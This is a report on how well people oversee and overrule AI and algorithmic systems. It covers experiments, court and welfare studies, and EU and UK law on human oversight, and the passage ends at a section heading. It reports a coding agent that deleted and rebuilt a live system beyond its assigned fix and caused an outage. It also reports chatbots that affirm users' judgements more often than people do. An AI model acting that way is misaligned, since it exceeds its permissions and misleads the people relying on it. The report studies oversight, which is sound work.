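Overseers can also judge a system's outputs better when they have the right information about its performance. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses a controlled study in which 272 participants learned about an AI's performance in one of five ways. Telling them its overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing them how it had performed on similar earlier cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. A radiologist might learn that an AI tool had misread four of the last ten scans taken after surgery. She would then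 know to doubt its readings of such scans, whereas an overall accuracy of 92% would give her the same reason to trust every reading.

The participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the system any better. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study of AI agents, people became more confident without becoming more accurate. Both results suggest that organisations shouldn't judge how well overseers understand a system by asking them.

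Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it explained its output. This could be because explanations help people spot errors or because they persuade people to accept advice that is usually good. People also did better when they and the AI handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons between experiments can't establish what caused the difference.

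The same ambiguity affects a Microsoft trial of the company's own agent for sorting emails that users had reported as phishing. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) reports that analysts with the agent reached 77% more accurate verdicts than a control group and found up to 6.5 times as many genuine threats per minute. This is a large practical benefit, but analysts could achieve it by accepting the verdicts of a good agent. Judging their oversight would require knowing how they did on the emails that the agent got wrong.

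### What happens to skill over time

These experiments show how people perform with a system, but not how years of reviewing its work affect them. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their estimates do not establish effects on learning or on whether people keep their skills.

Even a moderate loss of skill could make an overseer useless. With the 90% tool, the radiologist in the worked example raises accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. If her hit rate fell from 60% to 40% and her false-override rate stayed the same, she would lower accuracy by 0.5 points.

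Mitchell and colleagues draw on what Bainbridge in 1983 called the "irony of automation", the idea that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose the skill and awareness they need when it fails. They also review more recent work that links sustained use of AI to weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and less ability to recognise abnormalities.

Some of the measurements in that review are only loosely related to oversight. One study found decreased brain connectivity in people who used language models to write essays, but this doesn't show whether they had become worse at finding mistakes in an essay. A more direct test would measure how well people do a task unaided before and after several months of mostly reviewing AI work, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the task themselves.

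Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced software developers who oversaw coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers may have lost some ability to check the code, or they may just have been saving time.

People who learn a job with AI from the beginning may never acquire the skill to do it unaided. A senior radiologist who read thousands of scans before the tool arrived can draw on that experience for some time, but a trainee who has always seen the tool's flags first may have little such experience. The hospital might not notice this gap until the senior radiologists retire.

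Poor oversight could also make AI systems worse. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of degraded oversight. For example, if tired or unskilled overseers approved bad outputs and a developer trained the next model on those approvals, that model could learn to make more of the kinds of errors they had missed.

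### Decisions with more than one reasonable answer

Hit rates and false-override rates make sense only if an output is right or wrong, but much expert work consists of choices between several defensible options. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) tests what it describes as the usual assumption, that experts who delegate work to an AI agent still make these choices themselves.

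For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse data with Anthropic's programming agent. The task, described in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), took about an hour. Participants estimated how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended whether to expand or end the programme. They had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that option, but its hidden instructions told it to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other.

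Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The agent also had a preference about the final recommendation, but this had a smaller effect than its influence on the earlier choices and was not statistically significant. The agent's four randomly assigned preferences were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

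Timing explains part of this. KIberblick reports that for 77% of the choices, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and many participants probably had no opinion yet. But participants who had already taken a position still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them.

Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, since both options were reasonable and the participants may have found its arguments convincing. They were also new to the subject matter, nearly a third had at most two years of experience in analysis, and the researchers had told the agent to take sides. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often experts miss errors. It does show that people can be fully entitled to make a decision, believe they have made it, and still leave most of it to the system.

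A reviewer looking for errors wouldn't notice this influence, because each analysis could be sound. The effect would appear only across many analyses. Without instructions on what to favour, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts used it, their reports might agree mainly because the agent tended to make the same choices, and readers could easily mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

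## Do people with the right to overrule use it, and use it well?

People with the right to overrule an algorithm often do, but many of them make its decisions worse. In one American city, about 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better, and often disregarded risk scores that a software fault had made wrong. People may override an algorithm badly because they misjudge the case, because they care about something the algorithm ignores, or because their institution gives them poor reasons to agree or disagree with it.

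### Policies that rely on discretion

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee government algorithms. They took three approaches:

- Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means. Many of these let the person affected ask for a human review afterwards.
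- Fourteen stressed that officials must have discretion to depart from the algorithm. This is normative oversight, with little said about what the officials must understand.
- Seven called for "meaningful" human input. They suggested that officials must have the authority and competence to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh all the relevant information. This combines normative and cognitive oversight.

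Green argued that none of these approaches protects people reliably. An official who approves every output without reading it can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials with real discretion often used it badly. American judges frequently detained defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing, and police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were.

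Green also argues that these policies do harm by making flawed algorithms look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can only improve sentences by changing some of them. The court could reply that a score may change the outcome of a close case as one factor among several, but that doesn't answer Green's main point, which is that discretion can't make up for a score too inaccurate to use.

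Later field studies support the claim that discretion often makes decisions worse. They also show that some people use it well, which a general conclusion about "human oversight" leaves out.

### Bail judges

In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who saw an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. According to NBER's summary of the work, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode the algorithm by detaining 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and releasing 54% of those it recommended detaining.

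A stricter judge will see less misconduct simply because she releases fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss a court date or commit a new offence. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have done so, her overrides made her decisions less accurate. A judge who released fewer people than the algorithm recommended, but kept to its ranking, would have matched it at her own release rate.

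As with parole, the records show only how released people behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient judges released the kinds of people whom strict judges detained. The researchers used the outcomes of those releases to estimate how the detained people would have behaved if released.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

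The weaker judges also reacted more to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, they became up to 12 percentage points less likely to release other defendants, while the stronger judges showed no such pattern.

Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result in hiring, where Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who often overrode recommendations made worse hires. A high override rate therefore shows that people use their authority, but not that they use it well.

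### Child-welfare workers and the faulty scores

When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, a call worker decides whether to investigate. Since August 2016 the workers have seen a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, a worker needs a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate.

For a time, a software fault fed wrong inputs into the tool, often zeros in place of real values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated what each score should have been, so they could compare how workers treated correct and incorrect scores in real cases. Researchers could not ethically have set this up as an experiment. The data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

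After the tool arrived, the workers' choices of which reports to investigate moved closer to its scores, though they still investigated about 45% of reports, as before. But they didn't follow the scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. Of the reports they investigated, social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated ones and only 15% of the others.

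They were less good at recognising scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all reports that the tool flagged as needing approval to dismiss, and 57% of those flagged by mistake.

The workers may not have realised that any score was wrong. They could see the county's records and knew what the caller had said, so they could judge the risk for themselves. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped, but the study could not test whether either did, and newer workers might do worse.

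This may explain much of the contrast with the bail judges. A worker who sees several earlier reports about a family has good reason to doubt a score calculated as if there were none. A bail judge usually has no comparable sign that a prediction is wrong, because the algorithm has the right inputs and the future is hard to predict. The Allegheny study supports giving overseers access to the original records, but it doesn't show that they can improve on a tool that works properly.

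### Overrides and discrimination

People with the right to overrule a system can correct its bias or add their own. In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the score but departed from it in systematic ways.

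Black defendants received sentences 12–24% longer than those of white defendants with the same score, according to Lumbroso's account of the study. The gap barely changed under an alternative score designed to test whether the Black defendants were riskier. However, the study didn't establish that adopting the tool had widened the gap.

Ho found a similar pattern in a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny, described in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024). Judges sentenced Black and white defendants about equally harshly based on their risk scores alone. But when the tool recommended probation, judges more often refused it to Black defendants, whose jail terms averaged a month longer than those of similar white defendants.

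By contrast, *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes research in Allegheny County in which the tool's recommendations were racially biased and workers reduced the bias by overriding them. De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at overall investigation rates and found that the tool did not significantly change racial disparities.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers resist a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI programmed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The 1,411 participants were equally likely to follow either AI, according to the Commission's summary. Using the fair AI reduced gender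 bias in their decisions, although their own biases still affected the results.

It is less clear how much the participants relied on the AI. In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues report that people followed the advice in 55% of cases. In an article on the project, the EU Policy Lab (2024) writes that they "largely ignored" it. Both could be right if people would have chosen the recommended candidate about 55% of the time without the advice.

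In either case, the right to reject discriminatory recommendations didn't lead people to reject more of them. One reason may be that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A recruiter who sees a recommendation to hire a qualified man can't tell whether the system would have recommended an equally qualified woman. Participants also told interviewers that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Better information about the system would help people detect discrimination, but an employer would have to change its instructions or incentives to shift those priorities.

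### Who gets the blame?

An official deciding whether to follow a recommendation may think about who will be blamed for a mistake. In bail decisions, the risk of blame is greater for releasing a defendant than for detaining one, because people can see when a released defendant commits a crime but not whether a detained defendant would have behaved well.

A change in Kentucky's law shows how a recommendation can affect judges' use of their right to overrule. Judges already knew whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, the state began recommending that they set no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, without changing how it calculated risk. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares these defendants with high-risk ones, for whom there was no new recommendation.

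Decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Part of the increase could have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels but now had to consider them by law. After accounting for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

If recommendations only informed judges about risk, this one should have had little effect. Albright's explanation is that it protected judges from blame: "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature" (quoted in McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). But judges might also have followed the recommendation because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, and it is hard to tell the two motives apart from the data.

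Fear of blame can't fully explain when judges overrule an algorithm. In Angelova and colleagues' study, judges released more than half of the people whom the algorithm recommended detaining. If fear of blame dominated, we would expect such releases to be rare, since a judge would look reckless if the person reoffended.

Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes how social workers who use predictive tools can be blamed whether they override the tool or follow it. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override it and a tragedy occurs, and for enforcing the bias if they follow it and it discriminates.

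### The moral crumple zone

A person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, whom Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", can still be partly at fault. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. Green reports that the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the three companies behind the system blamed its users. The detective could have investigated more carefully. But the chief and the companies had chosen to deploy the system, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96% of the time.

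*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) applies the idea to AI agents. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a defect in a service that tracks customers' costs. It deleted and rebuilt the live system instead, which caused a 13-hour outage. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that nobody could have stopped the agent in time. But someone could have narrowed its permissions beforehand, so it matters whether that was the engineer's job. Amazon required two people to approve changes, but had not extended this rule to agents.

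Medsker and Virmani add that, besides taking blame, overseers correct errors all day, and their employer then credits the system with being reliable. This could also hide how much the system depends on them, and managers who see few failures could then cut the time for checking.

### Time, duties and motivation

Medsker and Virmani argue that most companies set up AI to process as much work as possible, which leaves reviewers too little time to evaluate what they approve. Their argument is plausible, but they don't measure how speed targets affect overrides.

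In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, four groups of experts in computer science or psychology oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

Participants preferred other approaches, such as using what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for undeserved points, or focusing on borderline grades. Some chose tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. That might keep an overseer motivated, but those tests are not necessarily the ones the AI grades incorrectly.

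The workshop participants wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for, to understand how the AI reached its grades, to contribute something meaningful, and to talk to other overseers. The researchers turned these wishes into twelve considerations for designing interfaces. The workshops don't show whether giving overseers what they asked for would make them catch more errors.

Unclear duties are a particular problem when people disagree about the standard a decision should meet. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises the question of whether an employer's overseer must apply the provider's interpretation of fairness. Suppose the provider designs a hiring tool to select men and women at equal rates, while the employer wants to select whoever scores highest on a test. The same recommendation could be correct by one standard and wrong by the other, so an overseer who doesn't know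 which standard to apply can't know when to overrule it.

### Oversight as a set of relationships

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends more on relationships among the people around an AI system than on one person's relationship with it. Those people include the professionals who use it, its developers, and the people its decisions affect.

Banks draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who hold that professionals produce expertise by interacting with others rather than simply possessing it. A radiologist may learn that a scan is unusual by discussing it with a colleague. If an AI system's confident answer makes her less likely to ask, she loses some of the understanding she would need to overrule it. Chatbots may make this worse by affirming users' judgements. Banks cites a study in which leading language models did so 49% more often than people did,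 and users preferred the models that did.

Relationships with developers also matter, because users may notice that a system keeps making the same mistake, but often only its developers can fix it. Without a way to reach them, users have to keep overriding the same error.

This argument helps explain why giving one person more authority may achieve little, but it doesn't test whether closer relationships produce better overrides. Colleagues can share prejudices as well as knowledge, and a group that distrusts a good system may encourage its members to override it wrongly.

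### Understanding, values or the institution?

An override that looks like a mistake may reflect a different aim. Judges in Virginia were often lenient towards young defendants despite their high risk scores. Youth is a strong predictor of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable. In their 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that if judges had always followed the scores, young defendants' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. The actual increase was 4 points. Someone who judged these overrides only by reoffending would count many as errors, even though the judges may have known the risk and accepted it.

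Stevenson and Doleac suspect that earlier research overestimated judges' prediction errors for this reason. This objection applies less to Angelova and colleagues' results, because the law told those judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar within groups of defendants of the same age, race or type of charge. Most of the bad overrides in that city therefore look like failures of understanding. The Virginia judges were lenient towards young defendants mainly because of their values, and whether that leniency was bad depends on whether youth should reduce a sentence.

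The racial gap in Virginia is harder to classify. Judges may have been prejudiced, may have wrongly believed that Black defendants were riskier than their scores indicated, or may have known something relevant that the researchers didn't. The institution also failed, because it didn't require judges to explain why they refused an alternative to prison when the guidelines allowed either choice. Lumbroso notes that researchers could see the pattern only by analysing many cases together.

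Different data would help to separate these explanations:

| Possible cause | What researchers would need | What would point to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Outcomes for similar cases assigned at random to different decision-makers | Worse results than the algorithm's on an aim that everyone accepts |
| Values | The decision-maker's own risk estimate, recorded separately from the decision | Accurate estimates, but decisions that consistently favour or disfavour some group |
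| Institution | Decisions before and after a change in blame, workload or instructions | Different overrides from the same people with the same information |

Few institutions record all of this. Most court data include the score and the decision, but not what the judge believed about the risk. Written reasons would help, although a judge can invent a plausible reason after deciding. If the judge records a risk estimate before deciding, it is harder to adjust afterwards, and researchers can compare it with what released defendants go on to do.

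## What does the law require of each form?

The EU's AI Act requires both forms of oversight for *high-risk systems*, which cover many uses of AI in medicine, hiring and justice. Providers must build systems that people can understand and overrule, and deployers must appoint people with the competence and authority to do so. These duties don't apply yet. EU data protection law already applies, but it applies a narrower test, based on whether a machine made the decision alone.

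### Five things an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, lists five things that a high-risk system must enable its overseers to do.

| Point | The overseer can | What this concerns |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, monitor it, and detect and address anomalies | Mostly cognitive oversight |
| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias | The overseer's own judgement |
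| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Cognitive oversight |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Entitlement to overrule and power to intervene |
| (e) | Intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe stop | Mainly power to intervene |

Points (a) and (c) do not require an understanding of the system's internal computation. A radiologist would need to know that the head CT tool performs poorly on scans taken after surgery and what a score of 30% means for her patient, but not how the network produced the score.

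Point (b) concerns the overseer, not the system. It is closest to the condition Sterz and colleagues call self-control, but it is weaker, because someone can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it when tired.

Point (d) is hard to reconcile with the Better Decision Argument. It applies "in any particular situation", and nothing in it makes the ability to override depend on whether overrides improve the results, even though the stated aim of Article 14 is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the CT tool became more accurate than the hospital's radiologists and the hospital forbade them to overrule it, the hospital might still argue that individual overrides were no longer "appropriate and proportionate", a qualification that covers all five points.

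All five points are compatible with a person on the loop. Article 14 requires people in the loop in only one case, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks matter because the second person may repeat the first person's errors after seeing their answer, in which case the second check adds little.

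The two-person rule does not apply to police, border, migration or asylum work where the rule is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match can do the most damage in these settings, as the wrongful arrest in Detroit showed.

### Who gives the overseer authority?

A provider can install an override button, but the deployer, such as a hospital, decides who may press it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Competence and training support cognitive oversight, while authority is the right to overrule the system.

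On the most natural reading, one person must have all of these. On that reading, the overseer of individual scans could not be the trainee who can spot a missed bleed but may not change a report, or the director who may suspend the tool but can't read a scan.

The Australian aged-care tool shows why the Act needs both articles. Its override function is roughly what point (d) requires of a provider. If EU law applied, the department's instruction not to override ongoing support levels would raise the question of whether assessors had the authority Article 26 requires. The department could reply that they had all the authority their role made "necessary".

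"Support" is the only word in the list that could cover time. The Act sets no maximum caseload and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a hospital could appoint a well-trained and fully authorised radiologist and then give her more scans than she has time to check.

Article 26 also turns the right to stop a system into a duty. A deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk, even when people use it as instructed, must suspend it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The deployer can do this only if the people who see the errors report them, which few physicians in the heart-sound experiment did.

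### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. There are now two starting dates:

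- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring, policing and the courts.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, listed in Annex I. A head CT tool would normally belong here, because EU law treats diagnostic software as a medical device.

Systems already on the market get more lenient treatment. For example, the duties apply to a hiring tool launched before December 2027 only if its design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using an older tool for years without the Act requiring it to appoint a qualified overseer. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

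The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty that supports cognitive oversight. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Now they only have to take measures to support its development. The stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems have competence and training still applies.

### Adding a person doesn't make a system low-risk

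According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid these duties by placing a person between the system and the decision. A system's category depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement doesn't change. High-risk systems must have human oversight, so having it can't be a reason to classify a system as not high-risk.

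Under the guidelines, a high-risk system stays in that category even if a human reviewer has full power to overturn its output, because the passage on human involvement doesn't distinguish between people who can overturn an output and people who can't. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) describes this rule correctly but too narrowly when it says that a person who cannot in fact overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

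Human involvement can still matter indirectly, because a provider may exempt an Annex III system that only does a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, compares past decisions for patterns, or prepares for a human assessment. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for could qualify, but software that ranks the applicants could not. A system that recommends an outcome in a particular case could not qualify either, because the European Commission considers that such a recommendation plays a decisive role even when a person decides. Systems that profile people never qualify.

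For systems that look for patterns in past decisions, the draft also explains what "proper human review" means. Suppose software finds that a teacher's grades for one class are out of line with her earlier grading. Before anyone changes a grade, a person has to consider that finding together with everything the teacher took into account. The software must explain the discrepancy as well as flag it. This is a demanding standard of cognitive oversight, but it applies only to this exemption, and the guidelines are still a draft.

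### Decisions made "solely" by machine

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

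The EU data protection authorities' guidelines on Article 22 hold that a token human gesture doesn't stop a decision from being based "solely" on automated processing. Under this reading, a bank couldn't avoid the article by having a clerk click "approve" on every automated refusal. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Meeting this standard requires both forms of oversight.

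The EU's Court of Justice went further in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she wanted to know how SCHUFA had assessed her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A different ruling could have left the woman without an explanation, since SCHUFA could have refused to give one and the lender wouldn't have known how SCHUFA had reached the score.

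The ruling focuses on how much the score determined a person's decision, rather than on whether someone was involved. A loan officer's right to lend to someone with a poor score doesn't keep the score outside Article 22 if poor scores lead to refusal in almost every case. The court didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes too strong, so many intermediate cases remain uncertain.

The GDPR and the AI Act treat a good reviewer differently. If a hiring manager studies each of an AI tool's recommendations and often rejects them, her decisions probably fall outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The tool is still a high-risk system under the AI Act, and her employer will have to show that she has the training and authority to oversee it.

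### Informed and independent review in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can make regulations on which cases count as meaningful involvement.

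The same Act allows more automated decisions than before. Unless a decision uses especially sensitive data, such as health records, organisations can generally make significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Much of the human involvement therefore now comes after the decision and depends on the affected person asking for it.

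In a report of 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). A reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

Independence in this sense is more than Article 14 of the AI Act requires, since awareness of automation bias doesn't guarantee a separate judgement. It would also be hard to achieve, because the experts who mostly adopted the choices of Anthropic's agent would probably have described their views as independent.

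The committee's standard, as Crick reports it, is mainly cognitive. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission to act on her judgement and the practical power to do so in the time available. He also points out that the person affected may not know that AI played any part. Without notice and reasons, they can't ask for the human review that UK law offers them.

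The committee also recommended a risk-based AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body. These are proposals to the government, not current law.

### Does the law expect too much vigilance?

Critics object that the AI Act relies on more attention than people can sustain. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. Knowing about automation bias would not make the job less monotonous. Bauer cites a randomised study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

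In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier trace the problem to how the Act divides responsibility. The Act requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but much of the bias comes from interface design and working conditions such as time pressure. They question whether the law should require awareness when it could regulate the risk of bias directly. They also propose that the technical standards spelling out the Act's requirements refer to current research on how people work with AI.

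A defender of the Act could answer that awareness is only one of five points. Article 14 also requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", with suitable interface tools, and that the measures match the risks and the context of use. An interface that leads most users to approve everything arguably fails that test, even if it displays warnings. This reading is fair but depends on regulators and standards bodies defining "effectively" in measurable terms.

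Providers could also design systems that require less vigilance. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which a system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system proceeds alone if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several, so the overseer can concentrate on the uncertain cases. For some tasks, this method has produced more accurate decisions than having people choose from every possible answer.

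However, this saving in attention could create a problem under the GDPR. If the decisions were about loans, every case with a single proposed answer would be decided without human involvement, so the lender would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. Under the AI Act, someone would still have to be able to override a confident answer that turned out to be wrong.

### Can anyone see whether oversight is real?

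EU countries must set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for breaking the AI Act, but a regulator can penalise only what it can detect. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, argues that a regulator can see whether an organisation appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether the overseer could catch an error. Overseers can also lose skill when they work with a better system, and that loss is just as hard to see.

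Bauer's alternative is a contract in which a company promises to pay if its work fails. Suppose a hospital sends its scans to an outside company, which uses an AI tool and says that capable radiologists oversee it. A company with good radiologists will rarely have to pay, so it can afford to promise a large payment, while a company that only pretends to have them can't. The hospital could then use the size of the promised payment to judge which kind of company it is dealing with.

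The promised payment has to exceed the hospital's loss, because the hospital can't always prove that the company failed. If a failure costs the hospital €100,000 and it can prove 60% of failures, the payment must be at least €100,000 ÷ 0.6, or about €167,000, for the hospital to break even on average. The hospital is less likely to prove a failure if the software that checks the work relies on the same AI model as the software that produced it, because both may make the same mistakes.

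Courts might not enforce a payment that large. Under English law since 2015, a court will refuse to enforce a payment for breach of contract if it is out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. Bauer's main assumption is that courts will enforce the whole promise if they accept preserving human skill as a legitimate interest, and will otherwise award only the actual loss. In the model, courts accept that interest only if such promises separate good companies from bad ones.

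Expectations in the model can therefore be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects courts to award only €100,000, no promise can distinguish one company from another, so courts see no interest worth protecting and keep awarding €100,000. An expectation that courts will enforce large enough sums can also sustain itself. For England, Bauer puts the tipping point at about 1.77 times the actual loss. If insurance were unavailable for long enough, companies could no longer credibly promise so much, and expectations could fall below that point. The return of insurance would not by itself restore them.

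The danger in this model is that enforceable payments are too small to reveal good oversight, not that heavy penalties make overseers worse. Bauer proves that this result follows from the model's assumptions, and a computer has checked part of the proof. But the tipping point comes from calibration, not data on contracts, and Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human skill as a legitimate interest.

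The trap may also be easy to avoid. The English rule covers only payments triggered by a breach, so the parties could write the sum into the contract as an ordinary debt that falls due when a report proves wrong. Bauer accepts that the cost of drafting such substitutes caps the harm. The claim that a regulator can't verify an overseer's ability also seems too strong, since a regulator could arrange for known errors to be added to her queue and count how many she catches.

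### When there is no single output to overrule

AI agents raise a different problem for Article 14. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, conclude that the Act's oversight duties are ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and lost money over the month. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

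A person with the right to reverse any one output would have had trouble using it here, because one discount may be good business and the mistake shows only across many sales. The Act partly addresses this. Overseers must be able to monitor and stop a system's operation as well as override its outputs. The European Commission would also treat linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, so a provider couldn't escape the duties by splitting the work among them.

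These answers help only if the agent is high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many agents are not, because the category depends on intended use and not on how independently the system acts. An agent that screens job applicants would need an overseer with training and authority, while one that spends a company's money on vending machine stock would not.

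## How can each form of oversight be tested?

A hospital can test cognitive oversight by planting known errors among an AI system's outputs and counting how many its overseers catch. It can test normative oversight by having an overseer overrule the system and following what happens to her decision. She may pass one test and fail the other, so the hospital needs both. It also needs to find out whether the system does less harm with its overseers than without them.

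### Checklists and experiments

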